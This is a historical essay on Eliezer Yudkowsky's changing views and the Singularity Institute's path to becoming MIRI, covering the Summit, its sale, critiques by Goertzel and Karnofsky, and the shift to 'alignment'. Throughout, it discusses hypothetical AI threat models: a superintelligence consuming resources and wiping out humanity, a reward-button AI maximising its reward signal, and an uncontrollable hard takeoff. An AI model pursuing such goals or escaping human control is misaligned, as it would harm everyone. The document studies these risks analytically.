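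Yudkowsky then went back to his 1997 design and saw that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". Insofar as the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He did not explain why, but a plausible reading is that a machine waiting to discover the meaning of life would first collect whatever is useful for almost any purpose, and would never stop if it never found one.

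The 1997 argument now failed whether or not there was a real moral truth. If there is one, the argument works only if every mind that grasps it will act on it. Yudkowsky had never stated or defended this assumption. He had equated "an argument that would compel any mind" with what people mean by "right". That left out the case in which moral truth exists and the machine knows it, but nothing in the machine's utility function refers to it. A machine could likewise predict exactly what people would hate and use the prediction only to get around their resistance. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

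Some philosophers would object that nobody can sincerely recognise an obligation without feeling at least some pull to act on it. That may be true of people, but the 1997 argument works only if it is also true of every machine that anyone could build, including one that picks its actions by a score that doesn't include obligations. Programmers could instead tell the machine to look for morality and obey it. But as one reader of the 2008 posts observed, they would then have to specify what counts as having found it, so humans would still have to answer the hard question.

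The other half of the argument is that nothing is lost if there is no moral truth. Yudkowsky noticed in 2008 that his cancelling trick works just as well if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero. The arithmetic is valid, because outcomes of equal value cannot affect a choice. But it gives no reason to think that, without a cosmic meaning, being killed and being left alone are of equal value to the people concerned. If their preferences count, the second term, which covers the case without a cosmic meaning, is no longer zero, and it matters more the less likely you think a cosmic meaning is.

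To show that an AI would be dangerous in practice, Yudkowsky also had to argue that a machine that isn't automatically good is unlikely to turn out good through luck or moderate care. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gives the reason as "the smallness of the target in the search space". Of all the outcomes that some utility function would score highest, very few include living people, because people are made of matter and use energy that could serve another purpose. When he explained this to others who hoped to build AI, they asked how he could be so sure that they would not win the lottery.

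The lottery comparison is inexact because programmers don't draw a goal at random. Their chance of missing a small target depends on how well they can aim. Yudkowsky's real complaint was that neither he nor the programmers knew how to aim, and that the programmers took their own ignorance as grounds for hope. This claim is weaker than the one about intelligence and goals, since it would stop being true if somebody learned how to aim.

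### Stopping

Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop, which meant telling people he was not ready to write code. This was embarrassing in a field where a programmer with a funding pitch got more respect than someone who admitted to missing a piece of theory. He decided not to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have been vain. He also refused to take comfort in the lack of a working program, because he had intended to build one.

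Yudkowsky used to argue that it was best to go ahead with incomplete knowledge because time was running out. He later compared this to finding clever reasons to step on ground that might contain a landmine, since even excellent reasons would not stop a mine from going off.

The date of this realisation is uncertain. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, put it in "late 2002", but a reader who had followed his work at the time remembered the change coming about a year earlier. The only mailing-list message from those months that bears on the question is dated 9 December 2002, and another reader quoted it under the same post. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, and offered them his ideas if someone put up at least a hundred million dollars a year. He wrote that humanity was not paying enough attention for that,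 and that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader could not tell whether he wrote this before or after the realisation. The message doesn't settle it, though he still seems to have felt short of time.

### What a year of delay costs

The plan of 2000 was supposed to end about 150,000 deaths a day, so by Yudkowsky's own standards, stopping it would mean about 55 million more deaths for each year of delay. But about 6.1 billion people were alive in 2000, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 61 million lives in expectation. That would offset about 13 months of delay, and a ten-point reduction would offset about eleven years.

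This calculation depends on the assumptions that a successful Singularity would end death immediately and for everyone, that every life counts equally, that people not yet born count for nothing, and that the time gained would make the AI safer.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that the AI will almost certainly turn out well. If building it now has an even chance of killing everyone, then on average half of the people who die during a delay would have died anyway, so the delay causes only about 27 million additional deaths a year. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then make up for a little over two years of delay. If a design is certain to kill everyone, delaying it causes no additional deaths, and Yudkowsky now believed his own design was certain to do so.

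In 2000 he would have attacked a different assumption, that nothing else goes wrong during the wait. Suppose each year of waiting adds one percentage point to the risk of a nanotechnological war that kills everyone. A year's delay then means 61 million expected deaths on top of the 55 million ordinary ones, and the safety work has to cut the risk from AI by nearly two points a year to offset them. If waiting adds five points a year to the risk of war, the work has to cut the risk from AI by nearly six. The case for hurrying depended far more on those guesses about nanotechnology than on the daily deaths.

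Bostrom dropped the assumption that future people count for nothing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread through the surrounding galaxies. Even on his cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling them loses a hundred trillion potential human lives. He still put preventing extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay wastes only a tiny part of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

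The increase from 13 months to ten million years comes almost entirely from counting people who do not exist yet, which many readers will refuse to do. Bostrom acknowledged that speed matters much more if only existing people count, because they benefit only if the technology arrives in their lifetimes. He returned to that case in later work on timing.

All these calculations assume that humanity chooses together to delay, but Yudkowsky could delay only his own project. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made this objection in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome is good. Both could be right, in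 which case a careful team that stops saves nobody unless the other teams stop too.

### A wish for everyone

The change was complete by May 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. One is to keep a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, which he thought was fairly straightforward in theory. Another is to choose something nice for the AI to do. The hardest is to design a framework for goals that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

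Yudkowsky gave examples of how easily the plan could go wrong. An AI trained with a reward button may fill the Solar System with ever-larger numbers that stand for its total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may meet that goal by covering everything in tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky then listed what it takes to kill everyone, which he considered a much easier problem. Someone could try things until a few worked, without understanding why, and combine them into something that improves itself. They could also use directed evolution, or wait for faster computers, which help blind search but not Friendly AI. Before 2001 he had wanted people to pursue evolutionary programming, improvised rules of thumb and anything else that looked promising, preferably all at once. He now counted methods like these among the ways to cause extinction. He also apologised for still saying "Artificial Intelligence"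 when "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate, which fits his account of the insight he had in 2002.

Most of the essay is about choosing something nice. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

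He proposed three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote.

The AI should also be more willing to prevent things than to impose them. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it might be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop, call a programmer or shut itself down.

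This proposal has a large gap, because Yudkowsky did not know how the AI would get from a person's brain to their volition. He called that step "something complicated", and he called the three measures ad hoc. He also thought that while nobody could make an AI want anything in particular, arguing about what a Friendly AI should want was a dangerous distraction. He compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution.

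The proposal keeps one idea from his thinking in 1997, that a mind better than ours should answer the moral questions people cannot. But the standard is now what humans would want, and somebody has to build that standard into the machine before it starts.

### What he still wanted

Yudkowsky kept hoping for the singularity after he discovered that his design would have killed everyone, and he did not conclude that people should stay as they are. In his 2004 essay, he still looked forward to getting the funding, assembling a team and setting a superintelligence in motion before anyone else did so carelessly. In 2008 he wrote that when he thought of the bad hands people are dealt, he thought first of death and old age, and that he still saw intelligence as the lever that moves the world.

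He also kept his distrust of governments. He had become more sympathetic to people who warn about reckless technology, and had lost much of his faith in science and private industry. But he still thought technology enthusiasts were more or less right about the harm regulation does, and that his old doubts about governments doing anything sensible about Friendly AI were "still pretty true".

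## 2006 to 2013: the Singularity Summit, its sale and the institute's new name

By 2006 Yudkowsky had believed for about four years that a carelessly built superintelligence would kill everyone. That year the Singularity Institute started the Singularity Summit, a public conference it held every year until 2012. The institute kept its hopeful name. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), executive director Luke Muehlhauser still thanked supporters for their help "as we work toward a positive Singularity".

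The word "positive" mattered because the institute did not expect a good outcome unless somebody worked for one. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) warned that an advanced AI might displace human civilisation within the next hundred years, perhaps only by using up resources that people need. It added that the institute had argued this since its founding in 2000. That claim is flattering, since Yudkowsky did not see how dangerous his own design was until about 2002.

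### Seven years of Summits

Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started the Summit at Stanford University, and Thiel helped fund it. It moved to San Francisco in 2007 and San Jose in 2008, then alternated between New York and San Francisco.

About 600 people came to the 2007 Summit at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, according to Reason (2007). That weekend they discussed, among other things, whether a superhuman AI would turn the whole Earth, people included, into computing hardware. The magazine reported that the institute's chief goal was to make sure such an AI would be friendly to humans, so the organisers were already openly concerned about the dangers.

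In its press release for the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) listed eight speakers and gave topics for four of them, none of which was the danger of AI. Kurzweil would talk about accelerating technological change, and the philosopher David Chalmers about moving human consciousness onto a computer network. Aubrey de Grey would discuss the ethics of extending human life, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber the mathematics of beauty and creativity. The release also quoted Kurzweil as saying that the conference got better each year "as we get closer to the Singularity".

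By 2012 the speakers included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, Google's Peter Norvig and, again, Kurzweil. The institute said the Summit attracted about 1,000 people, in a description of itself that Steunebrink (2012) sent to colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. Two-day tickets cost $635 in early August and were about to go up in price, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

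The conference brought in a good share of the institute's money. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* summarises the institute's tax returns (Form 990). Income from "program services" was $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. It fell to $1,203 in 2013, when there was no Summit, so nearly all of the earlier income probably came from the Summit. The 2012 figure equals about 465 tickets at $635. If 1,000 people came that year, they paid less than half that price on average, unless the institute recorded some of the ticket income elsewhere.

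One of the 2012 talks tested Kevin Kelly's jibe that people always expect utopia within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the institute looked at 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, from a database that went back to the 1950s. They reported two results, but neither is safe to use, because the newsletter that describes the study now carries a note that an error in the dataset lies behind the findings. The first was that the predicted dates did not tend to fall near the end of the predictor's life. The second was that many people had put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, which would have supported another part of the critique, that the dates keep slipping.

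### A second Singularity organisation

Kurzweil brought the word "Singularity" to a much larger audience than the institute could, and he used it in his own sense of accelerating change. Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, got the idea for a school while reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The two launched Singularity University in February 2009, with Kurzweil as chancellor. Scientific American's *Singularity University* describes a nine-week course costing $25,000 for about 40 students at a NASA site in Silicon Valley. Kurzweil said that exponentially growing information technologies could now address health, poverty and democratisation.

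These worthy aims have little to do with the intelligence explosion. A student could finish the course eager to start a medical technology company without ever asking what goals a self-improving AI would have, which the institute thought would determine whether anyone survived.

The organisations were separate, but some people were involved in both. Kurzweil advised the institute and had co-founded the university, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel advised both. Goertzel criticised the institute in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), but first had to explain to readers that it was not affiliated with the university. Supporters had the same trouble. One said that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute in a pub, anyone who knew the word "singularity" answered "ah, Kurzweil!" Another had to correct almost every journalist he spoke to.

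### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed. The institute was therefore helping to fund an attempt to build AGI about six years after Yudkowsky had decided that he was not ready to write one himself. Goertzel's relationship with the institute faded when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader.

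In October 2010, after Goertzel wrote about his AI project on his blog, commenters influenced by the institute told him that building AGI without proof that it was safe was much the same as killing everyone. They hoped he would fail. He called the view behind these comments the "Scary Idea", which holds that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is very likely to end the human race.

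Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will fairly likely improve itself so quickly that people cannot stop it (a "hard takeoff").
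4. If a hard takeoff begins with an AGI that is not provably Friendly, the result will very likely not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed many times and already took many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual, and he had no strong sense of the odds for how a takeoff would end.

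A reader replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. The concern was that programmers would find it hard to put a roughly human set of values into a machine at all, rather than that those values would drift. This is a good reply, because people can disagree about values for thousands of years and still all object to being taken apart for materials, while a machine's badly written goal might not rule out even that.

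The dispute about speed matters more. Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then decide what to do next, and might even pause. People have usually learned to make things safe this way, and the approach makes sense if AI improves gradually. But if an early system can suddenly take off, there may be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. Goertzel knew that his plan depended on gradual progress, but he gave no more argument for it than he had found for a sudden takeoff.

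He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine relies on our current understanding of physics, which keeps changing, and nobody knew how to define "safety" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He thought his own design, GOLEM, was closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build. These objections weaken the demand for a proof, but they don't make an unproven AGI any safer, so a pessimist could accept them all and conclude that nobody should build one.

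Goertzel's last argument was about the harm of waiting. One commenter had told him that going ahead without being certain of safety was "committing the Holocaust". He answered that someone who refuses to create beneficial AGI because of speculative fears is "killing my grandma". Goertzel made this argument against Yudkowsky's institute in 2010. Yudkowsky had made the same case in 2000, when he gave his four living grandparents as a reason to hurry.

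The institute's leaders answered Goertzel politely. In January 2012 Muehlhauser began a public exchange with him, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser started with what they seemed to agree on: involuntary death is bad and the right technology can prevent it, people can enhance themselves by merging with technology, and humanity is on a risky course in any case. Muehlhauser still held these old transhumanist hopes, even though he headed an institute that Goertzel accused of scaremongering.

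### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was an outsider with more influence over donors. In June 2010 he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell, 2010). He did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors, but he was open to changing his mind, so he planned to attend that year's Summit.

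He did not change it. In 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong and advised donors who accepted his arguments not to give to the institute for now, because he thought this would be better for its mission.

Karnofsky's first objection was that the institute's own plan would probably kill everyone. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built an AGI with a formal argument that its goal was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check that argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and that the first real test of this plan would be switching the machine on. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice.

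He also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given its data, and displays the answer. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but doesn't try to get the user to take it. An "agent" makes the same kind of calculation and then carries out the action. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, or could easily do so, and Karnofsky saw no reason why AGI should be different. He thought a tool-AGI could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

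Yudkowsky had written earlier that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals, because it must decide how to gather knowledge and which lines of thought to follow. Karnofsky found this vague. But the comparison with a map has a weakness, because anyone can check a route, while a tool much cleverer than its users might recommend a plan whose effects they could not follow. They would then depend on how the tool had chosen the plan, no matter who carried it out.

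Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario needed many separate things to come true. For example, it assumed a sudden jump to AGI, but specialised programs might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Such forecasts are easy to overrate. If, for illustration, five independent events each have a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

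He was just as hard on the organisation. Its staff appeared to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no impressive achievements to support this. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training and published little theory. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its budget for the year.

Supporters of the institute had pointed Karnofsky to its two most famous backers, Thiel and Kurzweil, as impressive endorsements, but after watching both speak at Summits, he concluded that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they might be supporting the institute because of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. If so, the conference may have attracted backers who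 did not share the fear it was supposed to spread. He said that clear public statements from the two men in support of the institute's arguments would shift his views somewhat.

Muehlhauser had seen a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In his reply, he generally agreed that each complaint was either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. He added in a comment under the post that the institute was going through "comprehensive changes". Karnofsky counted this in its favour. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both published longer replies later. Muehlhauser listed the Summit among the institute's achievements, saying it had brought in people who later made significant contributions, such as Chalmers, who wrote two philosophical papers on the singularity.

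The reply dealt with the organisation better than with the argument. Many supporters, however, relied on a different argument. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of those he met thought the goal so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. Yudkowsky and Vassar both rejected that reasoning.

### The sale

The change of name began with an offer to buy the Summit. Singularity University approached the institute in late 2011, Muehlhauser recalled in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he added that the institute decided to negotiate in mid-2012 and would have kept running the Summit if the university had not bought it.

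The offer therefore came before Karnofsky's 2012 critique. When he wrote it, he already knew that the institute was turning its rationality training into a separate organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality. His complaint that the staff spent too little time on theory may have encouraged them to accept the offer, but he did not start either change.

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name, not yet chosen, and would still co-produce the Summit in some later years. The university planned a bigger Summit built around the eight subjects it taught, which ranged from biotechnology to design and included AI and robotics as a single subject. In a short history of the Summit, it named Kurzweil and Thiel as the conference's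 founders and left out Yudkowsky.

In a comment for the press release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute began as a place to study self-improving AI, and that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. He also said that it was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

The institute opened a fundraiser the same day. It told donors in MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) that for 12 years it had largely worked on building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. It declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It said the movement was large enough to supply researchers if the institute could afford to hire them. It repeated this in the newsletter of 19 December and added that most of the money from the sale would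 go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", not daily operations, so the institute still needed donations.

The institute had already tried the kind of work it planned to do. In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász spent a week in Berkeley on one mathematical problem. A sentence such as "this sentence is false" creates a paradox in any formal system that tries to define truth for its own statements. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter*, the four showed that a system can avoid many of these paradoxes if it assigns probabilities to its statements instead of just calling them true or false. This matters for safety because an AI that redesigns itself has to reason about a mind at least as powerful as its own. The institute hoped that a similar approach would help with Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a formal system can trust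 its own proofs, but nobody had yet tried it.

This was a long way from a concert hall full of people listening to Kurzweil. The January newsletter still used the language of business to describe the sale. Muehlhauser called it the non-profit equivalent of a "successful exit", the moment when investors in a start-up sell their shares, and said that it gave the buyer a key asset in the "singularity brand space". (On MIRI's website the newsletter, dated 9 January, already uses the name MIRI, which the institute did not announce until three weeks later. Someone evidently changed the old name afterwards, as in several other posts from 2012.)

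Neither the announcements nor ProPublica's summaries of the tax returns give a price. The summaries' line for sales of assets is zero in 2010 and 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. They do not list what the institute sold, and the line must include other things, because it is minus $129,329 in 2014. The 2012 and 2013 total of $698,130 is therefore only a possible figure for what the university paid, perhaps in two instalments. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the returns for those two years along with accountants' reviews, which may give more detail.

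Whatever the price, the money mattered to a charity this small. Without asset sales, the institute would have spent about $12,500 more than it took in during 2012. In 2013 its expenses fell from $1.31 million to about $702,000. It no longer had to run a conference, and the Center for Applied Rationality was covering its own expenses.

### "MIRI"

On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI began its announcement with the sale, saying that it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It expected some supporters to worry that the new name did not describe its work in any detail, but said its market research showed that this was an advantage. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that the institute's work might change.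 MIRI gave the Institute for Advanced Study and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples of suitably bland names.

The new name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the shift towards technical research. The mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". MIRI did not say how many researchers it had asked or what other names it had considered.

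The new website, intelligence.org, followed in March. MIRI said the design, which put its research and advisers at the front, reflected its move from movement-building to technical research. Recordings of the old Summits stayed under the About page. By then the two people most involved in running and publicising the Summit had left. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, moved to Michigan. Michael Anissimov, who had worked on the institute's public communications for years, left in January because of the sale and a new communications strategy.

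Supporters who discussed the announcement online mostly liked the new name, and several were relieved to lose the old one. One said that "Singularity" sounded like pseudoscience to him. Another, who believed much of what Kurzweil says, found the word too close to "Immanentizing the Eschaton", an old phrase for trying to bring about heaven on earth. A third joked that the accurate name would have been the Singularity Institute for or against Artificial Intelligence, depending on which seemed like a better idea at the time. A fourth pointed out that the same people were still doing the same things.

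One supporter looked up "Miri" and found an episode of *Star Trek* in which a disaster has killed most of a planet's population. The surviving children think they are immune, and the crew has to persuade them that the danger is real. A staff member replied that the institute had not known about the episode.

### Why the name changed

Under the sale contract, Singularity University acquired the brand, so the institute had to change its name. There is no sign that it would have done so otherwise. If anything, it had been using the word more. It moved its website to singularity.org in July 2012, and that year it also launched a site for volunteers at singularityvolunteers.org. As late as December, it was planning an e-book titled *Facing the Singularity*. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the name change to 2012 and attributes it to a wish to reflect a focus on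 AI research instead of general futurism. That is consistent with the new name, but the timeline omits the clause in the sale that required the change.

People did confuse the two organisations, and both gave this as the reason for that clause. But it doesn't explain why the institute was the one to change its name, which was more than eight years older than the university's. The institute had put up with the confusion since 2009, and could have ended it by turning the offer down and asking the university to find another name. The university wanted the brand and had money to pay for it, which the institute wanted for research, and the institute had begun to care less about the brand's audience.

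A wish for respectability better explains why the institute chose its new name than why it gave up the old one. Once it had to pick a name, it asked the people it hoped to hire and followed their advice. But the reported complaint was about names that are too narrow or partisan, and nobody in the official account objects to "Singularity" in particular. "Partisan" may have been a polite way of objecting to it. The supporters' remarks about pseudoscience make that more likely, though they were speaking for themselves, not the researchers.

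The word "singularity" certainly did not impress some AI researchers. On the day the institute was renamed, Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied to a newspaper article in which the philosopher Huw Price had asked people to consider the dangers of a possible singularity. Dechter, who was working on AI algorithms, was not "remotely worried". However, he objected to the idea rather than the word, so the institute's new name is unlikely to have changed his mind. The institute had not been hiding the word from scientists either. The description it gave to IDSIA a week after the sale still mentioned the "growing Singularity movement".

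Of the possible reasons for the renaming, a changed view of AI has the least support in the record. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about ten years earlier, and the institute had spent most of those years warning about extinction under its original name. Its official statements about the renaming don't mention religion or a new view of the danger. The institute had changed its plan for dealing with the danger and would now spend more on mathematics and less on reaching the public, which made the old name less valuable to it and easier to sell.

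The word "singularity" also disappeared from the title of the planned e-book, which came out in 2013 as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. The sale may have contributed to this change too, but the announcement mentions only the institute's brand, the Summit and the web address. The book could presumably have kept its title, so the institute probably preferred the narrower term by then.

### The Summit without the institute

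The institute's monthly web traffic nearly doubled after it changed addresses. Singularity.org had averaged 14,843 visitors a month while the institute used it, and intelligence.org averaged 28,613 between its launch in March 2013 and the end of the year.

In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser also explained why he cared less about large audiences. In the institute's early years, Yudkowsky had appealed directly to people interested in future technology, but when he gave them the basic arguments about AI, their answers resembled free association. He then wrote for people who wanted to reason better. This writing included a long series of essays and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction. By 2013, when Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first found the institute, the most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by the essays.

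Muehlhauser may have been justifying a sale that had already happened. Two years earlier, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, had told Karnofsky that the Summit was a valuable place to discuss and spread these ideas (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Muehlhauser also credited Vassar, who had built up the conference, with contacts such as Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. Such people can matter a great deal to an institute even if they make up a small share of a conference's visitors.

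Singularity University did not hold a Summit in 2013 and had not scheduled another when Muehlhauser wrote his review. The San Francisco conference of October 2012 was the last in the annual series.

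## 2013 to 2022: "superintelligence" and "alignment" replace "singularity"

In June 2008 Yudkowsky published an essay titled *Optimization and the Singularity*. MIRI reprinted it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of his arguments with Robin Hanson, and changed the title to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". The old title still appears in the original post's web address, which is printed at the end of the chapter. MIRI told readers that the book contained "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations".

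The new title suits the essay, which is about feedback. Natural selection designed cats, which don't change how natural selection works. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains are still much like those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky called whatever does the designing a protected level, because its own products hardly ever change it. Sex and science were rare exceptions, and he thought each had sped everything up. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no protected level, so every gain in its skill at design would go into the next design. This argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves, which Yudkowsky criticised in the essay, or on Vinge's event horizon.

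Hanson's objections apply under either title. He pointed out that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a similar amount, although under Yudkowsky's scheme the arrival of humans should have mattered far more. He also thought that an AI able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his remarks about history, but that doesn't address the point about wisdom.

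MIRI (2013) released Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Singularity* as an e-book on 13 April under the title *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, but the text changed less thoroughly. On the website's front page, Muehlhauser calls the "intelligence explosion" the most important event in our history, while the same sentence in the chapter *My Own Story* still has "Singularity". There he also assures readers that the warning does not depend on Kurzweil's version of the idea. He left this assurance out of the front page, presumably because the new term made it unnecessary.

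On the discussion page for *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, one reader objected to the new name. He wrote that the book was emotional and had a utopian ending, but that "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal. Other readers wanted less emotion. One of them feared that Muehlhauser's opening account of losing his Christian faith would sound to people like "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!"

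Technical writing had begun to move away from "singularity" before the institute sold the brand, so the sale cannot explain the whole change. Around 2009, members of LessWrong drafted a "Singularity paper" whose abstract called the event an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and Louie Helm planned a chapter called "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" for a 2012 book, but its title now has "Intelligence Explosion" instead, though the abstract keeps both terms. The institute's researchers were therefore already starting to avoid the word in the year it moved its website to singularity.org. None of the six new research papers listed in MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) has "singularity" in its title.

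### Bostrom's reasons

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the clearest explanation of the change. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. On the first page he warned that the book was not about exponential growth or the other notions associated with "the singularity". He dropped that word because people had used it in many different senses and because it had gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations" (2016 paperback, pp. 3–4).

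Bostrom used the critics' word, "millenarian", though he shared much of the belief they were attacking. He said that most of the meanings and associations of "singularity" were irrelevant to his argument, but he did not say that Good's intelligence explosion, the idea he wanted to keep, was millenarian.

He also conceded that, since the 1940s, the expected arrival of machines with human-level intelligence had receded by one year per year. He thought twenty years was a convenient distance for a forecaster because it is near enough to get attention and may be about as long as the rest of the forecaster's career. But he took the failed predictions as evidence that the problem was harder than the pioneers had thought, not that it was impossible, and his case for taking the danger seriously did not depend on any particular date.

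The associations that bothered Bostrom had helped sell books. The publisher of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* quotes a reviewer who called it a "stunning, utopian vision of the near future".

Yudkowsky gave similar reasons in a 2016 interview with the journalist John Horgan for Scientific American. He said he had stopped using "Singularity" because it had become a "suitcase word", packed with too many incompatible meanings. When Horgan asked how his vision differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem, and that he did not expect people to merge with machines before the first superhuman intelligence. He also said that good outcomes would take hard work, and that it was false to tell people such outcomes would come by default. He still made the argument about self-improvement that he had made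 in 1998.

Some articles that discussed Bostrom's book still used the word "singularity". Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* argued that a self-improving mind is chaotic, like the weather, so for every case in which Bostrom's advice saves us, we can imagine another in which it kills us. If so, doing nothing would be just as risky. A decade later, a Quillette article (2024) credited the book with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious", and gave "the singularity" as another name for superintelligence.

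Some transhumanists noticed a change in substance. A writer for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treated risk as a threat to prevent rather than an opportunity.

### Research without a prophecy

Like "singularity", the term "Friendly AI" fell out of use. Around 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began writing about "value alignment", and MIRI called its 2014 technical agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend. People can work on it without expecting an intelligence explosion or believing that success would lead to any particular future.

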